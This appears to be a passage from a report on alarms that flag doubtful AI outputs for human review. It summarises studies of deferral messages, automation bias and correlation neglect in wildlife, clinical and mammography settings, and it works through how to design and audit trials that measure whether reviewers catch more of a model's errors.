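| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

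The models lost most or all of their lead over people on unfamiliar defendants, but people also got worse. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. If an alarm had sent these people 1,000 unfamiliar pretrial cases, they would have made nine fewer mistakes than the model, but with 1,000 unfamiliar biographies they would have made 82 more.

Other participants had help from the model, such as its prediction with the most important facts or words highlighted in colour. On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone. On unfamiliar defendants, some groups did slightly better than the model, but none of these gains was statistically significant. On unfamiliar biographies, every group again did worse than the model.

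The participants were online crowdworkers, not judges, and the screen did not mark the unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan also looked for the splits that most lowered the models' performance, so the models would probably have been further ahead with an arbitrary split.

Teams of people and AI often fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, teams did worse than this baseline by 0.23 standard deviations on average and beat it in only 30% of cases. The comparison is strict, since a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the model.

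Testing reviewers on familiar cases does not reliably show how well they will judge flagged ones. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted a rule for combining human and AI judgements on some topics, then applied it to a topic they had left out. The rule worked well on some new topics but not others, and the relationship between human and AI judgements could change in ways that were hard to anticipate.

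### Errors that people and models share

Suppose a model and a reviewer working alone each get 30 of 100 flagged yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about nine cases and they disagree on 42. The reviewer corrects 21 of the model's 30 errors, so h1 is 70%. If they share 24 errors, they disagree on only 12 cases and the reviewer corrects only six of the model's errors, so h1 is 20%, although the reviewer is just as accurate. Choosing the right answer every time they disagree would still leave 24 errors.

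In both cases, for each of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, they get one of its right answers wrong. The total therefore stays at 30 if the reviewer's answer always replaces the model's. Independent errors help only if the reviewer has some way to tell when the model is right.

Guo and colleagues derive a limit for rules that choose between two parties' answers according to how confident each party is. Above a certain level of shared error, no such rule can beat the better party, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are unsure. The result assumes an idealised model of confidence and doesn't cover a reviewer who finds new evidence, for example by ordering another test.

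People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds that a patient has pneumonia are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the evidence. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4, and normal blood tests divide them by 8, so the odds of pneumonia become 1 to 2. A model is given only the X-ray and outputs odds of 4 to 1. If the doctor has already taken the shadow into account, the model's output adds nothing. A doctor who treats it as separate evidence multiplies by 4 again, gets odds of 2 to 1, and changes the right decision to a wrong one.

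Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call this correlation neglect. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap adds up two log-odds, giving the AI's a weight β that represents trust:

combined evidence = ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

Here ℓ_H is the log-odds from the person's own evidence, ℓ_A is the log-odds from the AI's evidence, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When λ is greater than 1 − β/2, a more capable AI can make the person less accurate. With full trust (β = 1), this can happen once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. With β = 0.5, the threshold rises to three-quarters, so some distrust can protect people who count the shared evidence twice.

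The damage is usually modest in this model. For example, suppose a person is right 84% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. By the formula of Kong and colleagues, an AI that is right less than about 81% of the time lowers this person's accuracy, but never by much more than one percentage point. In data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with one of two older language models, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

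Radiologists seem to give an AI's information too little weight compared with their own and to ignore the overlap between the two, according to a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the researchers recommend giving each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. In an interview with MIT IDE, a digital economy initiative, one of the researchers suggested training AI on information that people are not already using.

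### Four messages about wildlife images

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested four messages that a system could show a person when deferring to them, using images from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether an image contained an animal. This can be hard because animals may be distant or camouflaged, and about 70% of the images are empty because wind or heat set off the camera.

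An ensemble of models gave each image a score from 0 to 1. The system deferred to a person when the score fell in a range where a person was more likely than the ensemble to be right, so it flagged uncertainty rather than novelty. It deferred about 1% of images. The ensemble was right on 97.8% of the images the system kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

The researchers picked 80 deferred images, exactly half of which the model had got right, and recruited 198 people online. Each person judged 20 images with each message, after ten practice examples, nine of which the model got right. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on every image. The published averages imply the two approximate values in the table.

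| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56.5% |
| Both the prediction and the deferral | About 59% |

The deferral message raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they took the message as a sign that the image was difficult, but the researchers did not measure how long people spent on each image. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, with or without the deferral message.

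When the model's prediction was wrong, people who saw only that prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points below their accuracy on the same images with no message. When the prediction was right, it raised their accuracy by 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to errors that people and the model shared. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its prediction could improve few answers. They were split on the images it got wrong, so more answers could get worse. The prediction most influenced people who were unsure.

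The model was right on half the images, so showing its prediction lowered accuracy by (8.7 − 5.1)/2, or about 1.8 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help when the model was right on more than 63% of the flagged images. Many alarms flag cases on which the model does better than that. In the earlier invented example of 2,000 checked cases, the model was right on 70% of cases even in the highest-scoring group.

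The 61.9% also doesn't mean that the deferral message helped people catch errors. Except when they saw the prediction alone, people were right about half the time on images the model got wrong, as they would have been by guessing. Most of the improvement therefore probably came on images the model got right.

Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images took the same survey. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but otherwise the messages affected them somewhat differently. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

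### Withholding wrong predictions from clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied a decision with several parts. They recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none.

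Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The remaining 134 saw most of the scores, and where the system withheld one, they saw a message that the model "defers to you". They had to confirm, before continuing, that a withheld score did not mean the patient did not have the condition. The system could withhold 28 of the 135 predictions, about a tenth of which were right. The table gives the results for those 28.

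| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered five of those points, and the remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant.

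With the predictions withheld, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they still missed 42% of needed treatments, a significant increase from 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check on their understanding. Or the scores still on the screen may have brought the other conditions to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the system withheld scores, so they probably noticed that scores were missing.

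Withholding raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training could help, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

The researchers in this experiment used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real detector wouldn't have those diagnoses and would miss some wrong predictions. If it withheld 60% of the wrong predictions and clinicians responded as they did here, their accuracy on cases with wrong predictions would be 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 50%, or 53%. A real detector would probably also withhold more correct predictions, and clinicians would lose whatever help those gave.

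The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the differences from that baseline. Clinicians might also take more care with real patients than in an online survey.

### Why the two studies differ

Deferral improved accuracy in one study and seemed to lower it slightly in the other. The results differ partly because the accuracy figures cover different cases. The model was right half the time in the wildlife study, while nearly all the predictions covered by the clinical figures were wrong. When the model was wrong, wildlife participants who saw the deferral message had accuracy close to chance. In both studies, showing people a wrong prediction made them less accurate.

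Their baselines also differ. The wildlife participants had all learned about the AI model before they started, and images with no message were mixed in with the others, so the comparison isolates the effect of the message. The clinicians judged their baseline cases before they heard about the model, so that comparison measures the effect of introducing the whole system.

Jabbour and colleagues emphasise the number of questions in each task. When the system defers on an image with only one question, the screen shows no other score to distract the clinician. When a task has several questions, a clinician may see a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, treat the pneumonia and stop there. A chest model with a dozen possible findings would create the same risk if it withheld scores for only some of them.

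### Telling reviewers that an input is unusual

Both experiments were about predictions that were likely to be wrong. A novelty flag instead means that the model was trained on few inputs like this one. Without a flag, reviewers may judge the model by its usual accuracy. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) identifies this as a problem when a model gives advice on out-of-distribution data. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on models under covariate shift.

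*Warnings and Endorsements* reports experiments in which people adjusted an AI's predictions. Ideally, they would adjust predictions more for outliers, which are cases unlike the training data. Suppose a model's estimates are typically 2 too low on familiar cases and 20 too low on outliers. Adding 10 to every estimate would make the familiar ones worse and correct only half the error on the outliers.

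In the first experiment, people's answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction when familiar cases and outliers were mixed together than when all the cases were of one kind. In a second experiment, warning people about outliers reduced the average distance by 35%, telling them when an input was familiar reduced it by 28%, and doing both reduced it by 49%. These messages still helped in a third experiment, where some inputs were only slightly outside the training range.

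This is encouraging for review alarms, but the messages depended on whether an input's values lay outside the range of the training data. Software can check that exactly for a table of numbers. X-rays have no such simple range, so an out-of-distribution detector for them will give some false warnings and some false reassurance.

False reassurance matters because people respond to such scores. In the online user study in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), people saw a number for how similar an input was to the training data, and they trusted predictions more when the number was high and less when it was low. If the model is wrong on an X-ray that looks familiar, a high number could make the error harder to catch. Showing that the system has low confidence also doesn't reliably make people cautious. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao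 and Liccardi (2020) found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system was not confident.

### Showing or hiding the model's answer

The evidence favours hiding answers that are mostly wrong, such as those for inputs from new classes. Under covariate shift, it may be better to show the answers with a warning. A detector usually can't distinguish these two cases, but an organisation can use past reviews to work out how often flagged answers are right. If it has enough cases, it can do this separately for each site or machine.

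A compromise is to have reviewers record their own judgement before the software shows them the model's answer. The organisation then also learns how often reviewers are right without seeing that answer. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, and reviewers who then see the answer could still count the same evidence twice if the model relied on evidence they had already considered.

If the model answers several questions about a case, a simple precaution is to hide all its answers whenever one is doubtful. This removes the contrast between visible and missing scores, but it also hides some useful scores. Requiring reviewers to rate every condition is probably not enough, because the clinicians in the respiratory study already had to rate all three. The message to reviewers could also be more explicit, for example "The model has not assessed heart failure. Please check for it."

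Reviewers also need to know why the detector flagged the case. "Unusual input" could mean an X-ray of the wrong body part, such as a knee, an underexposed X-ray, or a rare disease, and each calls for a different check. For a table of patient data, the software can show which value is outside the training range. For images, a nearest-neighbour detector could display the closest training images beside the flagged one, which might quickly reveal the problem.

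Explaining the model's answer to a reviewer can backfire. Liu, Lai and Tan let some participants change a defendant's details and watch how the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, these participants were more likely to find the help useful than those given fixed explanations, but they were no more accurate and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the reoffending task, they also named race and sex more often among the facts that had most influenced their decisions.

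### A second source of evidence

A second reviewer who looks at the same X-ray may make the same mistake as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of the model's errors, and a correction by either one is enough. If their misses are independent, together they miss 16% of the errors. If they miss the same errors, the second review corrects no additional ones. The true figure is probably between 16% and 40%, and an organisation can estimate it by having two people review a sample of cases separately.

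New evidence is more likely to help. For a chest X-ray, that could be an earlier image of the same patient, a side view or a blood test. A reviewer of a text answer could look up the original document. The software should not present a second model's answer as independent confirmation if both models learned from the same data.

An organisation with several reviewers could send a flagged case to someone who has disagreed with the model on similar cases and was usually right when they did. Disagreement alone is a poor guide, because a reviewer who guesses will also disagree often.

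### What the system does while a case waits

Until a reviewer decides, the system can act on the model's answer, hold the case, or handle it as it would without AI. If a reviewer can undo the answer later, the choice depends on two costs per hour: c for leaving a wrong answer in force, and d for holding the case. Acting on the answer costs p × c an hour on average, so holding is cheaper when

p > d/c

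If a wrong answer does 10 units of harm an hour and a delay does 2, the system should hold cases with more than a 20% chance of error. The length of the wait doesn't change this threshold if both harms grow at a constant rate.

Holding a flagged case for a reviewer matters when nobody can undo the action, such as sending a patient home with a dangerous condition. If that mistake does 100 units of harm and the chance of error is 30%, acting at once has an expected harm of 30. If each hour of waiting does 2 units of harm, holding the case does less harm for up to 15 hours. The organisation should therefore set a deadline for each kind of case and decide beforehand what happens if no reviewer has answered by then, such as calling a senior doctor.

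The default can also depend on the model's answer. A hospital that uses AI to sort X-rays by urgency could let a flagged "urgent" reading move a patient up the queue but never let a flagged "normal" reading move one down. If the model mistook a knee X-ray for lung disease, other patients would still wait a little longer, but a patient whose lung disease it missed on a flagged X-ray would not wait longer because of the AI.

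Until a flagged case is reviewed, its record should show that it is waiting for review. Staff could mistake a blank field for a normal result, much as some clinicians may have mistaken a missing score for the absence of disease.

### When there is no time to wait

Some decisions happen too fast for a person to take part. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a hypothetical jet on its final approach whose AI weather monitor misses a microburst, a violent local downdraught. By the time the crew notices, the aircraft is losing height and they have more to do in less time. An alarm that went off only seconds earlier might not help them much.

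Designers can compare the time available with the time a handover takes. A car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 120 metres while a remote operator takes eight seconds to understand the scene and decide. If the detector reacts to an unfamiliar object 60 metres ahead, the car has to slow down by itself before handing the case to the operator.

In such cases the flag has to start an automatic fallback, and a person can review the case later. If the fallback prevents the error but causes harm F, it is worthwhile when p > F/C. Gentle braking on an empty road does little harm, so even a 5% chance of a serious error may justify it. An emergency stop in fast traffic can cause a crash, so F is much larger and the threshold should be higher. F also grows when many systems fall back at once, because hundreds of parked cars can block a city.

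The fallback should not rely on the component the detector flagged. If a car's camera produces images unlike anything in the training data, the car should not use that camera alone to find a place to pull over.

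## Measuring whether the alarm raises the number of errors caught

Even a detector that flags the right cases can lower the catch rate if people check unflagged outputs less carefully. To find out whether this happens, an organisation has to compare how many errors people catch with and without the alarm.

### Four groups

A trial can have four groups of people judge the same cases.

| Group | What people see |
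|---|---|
| People alone | The case |
| Model | The case and the model's answer |
| Model and random flags | The same, with flags on cases chosen by lot |
| Model and detector flags | The same, with as many flags, placed by the detector |

The organisation mainly needs to know whether people with detector flags do better than people who see only the model's answers. The other two groups help explain the result. People working alone have no model errors to correct, so researchers count how often they are right on the cases the model got wrong. If they do better on those cases than people who saw the model's answer, seeing the answer is causing mistakes.

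Comparing the detector's flags with random flags separates the detector's value from the effect of extra attention. A new alarm may make people more careful for a while, whichever outputs it flags. Suppose people catch 45% of the model's errors with no flags, 48% with random flags and 50% with detector flags. Most of the gain comes from extra attention, and a simple reminder might help nearly as much.

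Random flags can also lower the catch rate. If they fall on 8% of cases, they leave about 92% of the errors unflagged, and reviewers who check unflagged cases less carefully will miss more of those errors. In a long session, reviewers may notice that the flags are random, so researchers should analyze the early cases separately. They should use random flags only on past cases, where a misleading flag cannot harm anyone.

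If few reviewers are available, the same people can work under each condition in a random order, with several weeks in between so that they forget the cases. The trial should use the threshold that the organisation plans to use.

A trial of an alarm could also compare a flag that people see at once with one that appears after they have made their own judgement. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, working alone, with an AI that gave no explanations, or with one that did. The AI's marks were visible either from the start or only in a later quality check. In the later check, median accuracy on individual awakenings was about 30% higher with explanations than without. The professionals worked faster when they saw the marks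 from the start, and most preferred this.

The choice of answer key also matters. People with AI help clearly beat unaided experts when Kraft and colleagues scored both against the clinical standard used to train the AI. That key favours the AI wherever experts disagree about the right answer, so the team also used a consensus of several annotators as a second key. For chest X-rays, a later scan or biopsy would be a better key than the rules used to label the training data.

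### A worked comparison

Consider 10,000 cases, of which the model gets 600 wrong. Without flags, people catch 270 of these errors, or 45%. The organisation then adds a detector that flags 60% of the errors. People correct 70% of the flagged errors and 20% of the rest, so the catch rate is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 42% + 8% = 50%

That is 300 errors, 30 more than before. But if people come to trust the absence of a flag and correct only 5% of the unflagged errors, the catch rate is

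0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5% = 42% + 2% = 44%

People now catch 264 errors, six fewer than with no alarm. The detector and the reviewers of flagged cases perform as well as in the first calculation, so a report on flagged cases alone would look equally encouraging. The alarm reduces the number of errors caught whenever people correct fewer than 7.5% of the unflagged errors.

The 20% may be far below 45% because the unflagged errors are harder to spot, not because the flags did harm. To tell, researchers should look at how people without flags do on the same errors. If they catch 62% of the errors that the detector would flag and 20% of the others, their total is about 45%. The flags then raise the first figure from 62% to 70%, which adds about five points to the total, and leave the second unchanged. If the flags instead lowered the second figure from 20% to 5%, that would take six points off the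 total.

Researchers also have to count the right answers that people overturn. If the detector flags 5% of the 9,400 right answers, reviewers see 470 of them with a warning. If the warning leads reviewers to overturn a tenth of those, they introduce 47 new errors, more than the 30 extra corrections.

### When a mammogram has no prompt

The best-known evidence that a missing warning reassures people comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places marks, called prompts, on areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. An out-of-distribution detector flags unfamiliar inputs instead, but a reader could take the absence of either signal to mean that all is well.

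Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The detection software had failed to mark 20 of the cancers correctly. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's prompts, and 19 others did so without them. The table shows how often readers recalled women with cancer for more tests.

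| What the software did | Readers with prompts | Readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Without them, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with prompts and 54% without.

Alberdi and colleagues did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers without prompts also recalled more of the correctly marked cancers and slightly more healthy women, although neither overall difference was statistically significant. They may have been more inclined to recall women in general, which could account for part of the gap on unmarked cancers. But that gap was 25 points, compared with 9 points for correctly marked cancers, so a general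 difference between the groups probably doesn't explain all of it.

The readers with prompts had good reason to trust the software. They had all taken part in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set contained nine, and nobody told them. Alberdi and colleagues disguised the change by keeping the number of cases and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the earlier sets. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Similarly, a detector could get worse after a hospital buys a new scanner, and its users might not notice.

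Alberdi and colleagues give two possible explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Telling readers to look carefully would be less likely to prevent the second kind of error, because they had already noticed the doubtful feature.

Reviewers can reasonably give some weight to the absence of a flag. In the worked example, 6% of all answers are wrong but only 2.6% of unflagged ones are, so a reviewer with limited time should spend less of it on unflagged answers. But reviewers may cut their checking by more than the detector's performance justifies, or keep trusting the detector after its performance has declined.

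### An average that hid harm

In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, both with and without the software. The trial found no significant effect of prompts on average. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) analysed the same data by the difficulty of each cancer and the skill of each reader. They measured difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without prompts, and skill as a reader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1.

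Prompts raised the share of cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points when the 44 less skilled readers judged the 45 easier cancers. They lowered it by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%, when the six most skilled readers judged the 15 harder cancers. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones, so it missed most of the cancers that readers most needed help with.

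The second result rests on only about 90 pairs of decisions, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. They also picked the best readers by their results without prompts, so some of those readers may have been lucky in that session and would have done worse in the other one anyway. They consider this unlikely because skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader recalled, but the p-value was 0.08, which doesn't rule it out. Even so, a trial of a review alarm should divide the results by difficulty and skill, using groups chosen beforehand.

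*The message matters* summarises experiments with similar results. When a prompt failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, people missed more cancers than they would have without help.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Researchers running a trial also need to know how many errors people catch when the model gives an answer without an alarm. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for eight abnormal findings in fetal ultrasound images. Thirteen American physicians judged 750 images with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software disagreed with the expert reference in 12% of cases.

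When the AI missed a finding, the physicians followed it 70% of the time, so they caught 30% of its misses. They followed about 76% of its false positives, so they caught about 24%. The false-positive figures are approximate because the paper gives slightly different numbers in different places. Both catch rates are well below the 45% in the worked example.

Still, the AI helped overall, raising the share of abnormalities the physicians found from 54.2% to 88.5%. Since they missed nearly half by themselves, they would probably have missed many of the abnormalities the AI missed anyway, so the 70% does not measure how often the AI misled them. Several of the researchers work for Sonio, the company that makes the software, and the physicians saw single still images instead of full examinations.

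Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured the misleading effect directly by planting errors. They told radiologists that the study was testing several AI programs on 90 chest X-rays, but a researcher had chosen all the "AI" results. The researcher labeled four X-rays with cancer as normal and eight healthy X-rays as abnormal. The radiologists first judged the X-rays without AI, then three more times with the same AI results in different forms.

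| How radiologists saw the results | Planted misses: cancers they did not follow up | Planted false positives: healthy patients they followed up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, which they believed would stay on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, which they believed would be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

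With AI, the radiologists caught 67% to 79% of the planted misses but only 14% to 20% of the planted false positives. The results without AI suggest that many of the X-rays with false positives already looked suspicious to them, which may be why they accepted those errors more easily. A test of an alarm therefore needs to measure the catch rate separately for the AI's misses and its false positives.

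Radiologists accepted more false positives when they believed the AI result would stay on file. They may have been reluctant to leave a record of disagreeing with the AI. A trial should therefore keep the same records as real use will, since reviewers may override the model less often if they know the system logs every disagreement.

Bernstein and colleagues analysed results from only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had not fully believed the cover story, so each figure for planted misses comes from just 20 decisions. Practice may explain part of the differences between sessions, because the session without AI always came first and the one with boxes last.

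The planted misses were also easy, since the radiologists caught nearly all of them without AI. A real model's errors are often harder to catch. In the mammography trial, for example, some cancers were harder for both the readers and the software. Researchers should therefore seed a trial with errors the model really made, and use the detector's scores to decide which ones to flag. If they plant only flagged errors, they cannot measure any harm that occurs when an error has no flag.

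### Tests with too many errors

Planting many errors makes a trial cheaper but can change how reviewers behave. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. When the study's three radiologists read the same mammograms without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

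Nobody had told the radiologists how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and became more willing to recall patients. The comparison is imperfect because the original radiologists were different people who also had earlier images and patient histories. Still, the change is large and is what one would expect from people who keep finding cancer.

Six weeks later, the radiologists read the same set with an AI whose threshold, taken from an earlier study, matched the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. With the AI, they recalled 75% of the women with cancer and cleared 86% of the healthy ones. After seeing the AI's information, radiologists in the two reading positions changed 168 of their individual judgements from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Most of these changes were improvements, but 57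 of the 168 were cancers, which is further evidence that people withdraw a correct suspicion when the software doesn't flag the case.

In a trial of a review alarm, a high error rate would probably make people distrust the model and check unflagged answers more carefully than they would at work. The trial could then fail to show that the alarm causes people to miss errors in unflagged answers. If the model is wrong 6% of the time in use, the fairest test would have errors in about 6% of cases.

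Researchers need about 1,560 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 45%. Someone who reads 300 cases at a 6% error rate sees 18 errors, so each group needs about 87 people. The study needs more people if each person's judgements tend to be alike, and fewer if the same people work both with and without the alarm.

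Harm from missing flags can be easier to detect, because the chance of catching each unflagged error may change more. About 75 judgements of unflagged errors per group would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 5% in the share caught, or roughly ten people with 300 cases each. A hospital that lacks the resources for the larger trial could still run this one. It could also spread the seeded cases over several weeks of ordinary work, provided someone removes each one before it affects a patient.

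### Gains in simulations

Many published results on sending cases to people come from simulations on past data. Researchers take old cases with known outcomes and known radiologist decisions, apply a rule that assigns each case to the model or to a person, and add up the resulting decisions.

Google DeepMind (2023) used this approach for CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI model and when to defer to clinicians. It uses the model's confidence score rather than an OOD score. In one scenario, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, and CoDoC did not send any actual cases to clinicians.

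*AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division of labour. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and an estimate of its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region, which is a form of confidence score. Using this measure, the strategy found 6.6 cancers and led to 23.7 recalls per 1,000 women, about the same as when two radiologists read every mammogram.

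*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would still have had to read 61.9% of the examinations. The study used 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Verboom told RSNA, the North American radiology society that published the study, that "we're not there yet" on leaving some mammograms unread. She also called for more research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure how much reading time the strategy would save, according to RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*.

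Besides leaving reading time unknown, these simulations assume that radiologists would decide each case as they did in the past. But the rule removes the clear cases and leaves a list with a different share of cancers, and the results of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that radiologists might judge such a list differently. They might also judge a case differently if they knew that the AI was unsure, as people did in the wildlife and respiratory-failure experiments on deferral.

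Past data also lack some test results. If the radiologists cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, she did not get the tests that would have shown at the time whether she had cancer. She may have had a cancer that appeared later, or none at all.

### Alerts in German breast screening

The largest observed result comes from PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use software with AI support. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them did.

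The software tagged examinations with very low suspicion scores as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before reading. For examinations with very high scores, it had what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. The radiologist first read these without any mark from the AI. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

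| Stage of the safety net | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger it | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Without the alerts, the other radiologist might still have spotted some of these 204 cancers. The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected may have included some cancers.

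After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. The study was much closer to practice than a simulation, but it was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and they used it more often on examinations that the AI classified as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists read the case, and they found similar results with several other methods, but other differences between the groups could remain.

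The "normal" tag is the closest thing in PRAIM to the absence of a flag. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal, but radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Calculating the catch rate for these unflagged cancers also requires the number that radiologists missed, which emerges only as women are diagnosed in later years. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on untagged ones. They may have relaxed because of the tag, or the tagged examinations may have been easier. Comparison with a group that read the same examinations without tags could distinguish between these explanations.

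PRAIM's alerts also differ from a review alarm in that they warn that the radiologist, rather than the model, may be wrong. The AI's score measured how suspicious an image looked, not how unfamiliar it was. If the AI confidently classified images from an unfamiliar machine as normal, neither the safety net nor the confidence rules in the simulations would send them for an extra look.

No published trial appears to have tested whether an actual OOD detector helps people catch more errors at work. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier experiments with outlier warnings on tables of numbers and with a similarity score shown to people online. They measured how far people's answers were from the best prediction and how much people trusted the model, not how many errors they caught.

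### Auditing unflagged cases

Once the alarm is in use, reviewers can estimate how many errors it misses by checking a random sample of unflagged answers. In the worked example, the detector flags 360 wrong and 470 right answers, which leaves 9,170 unflagged. If an audit of 400 of these finds 10 wrong answers, or 2.5%, there are probably about 230 errors among all the unflagged answers. That would mean the detector flagged 360 of roughly 590 errors, or about 61%.

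This estimate is rough because the sample is small. The true error rate among unflagged cases could plausibly be from 1.2% to 4.5%, which would put the share of errors flagged between about 46% and 76%. The organisation can narrow these ranges by combining monthly audits, as long as the model, the detector and the inputs have stayed the same. Even if an audit finds no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%.

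If people read the unflagged cases as part of their normal work, the auditors should compare the model's answer with the final decision. An error counts towards the catch rate only if a reader corrected it before it reached the record. The auditors shouldn't know which cases had no flag, because the missing flag could reassure them too. The organisation can hide this by mixing flagged cases into their sample.

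### Reliance drills

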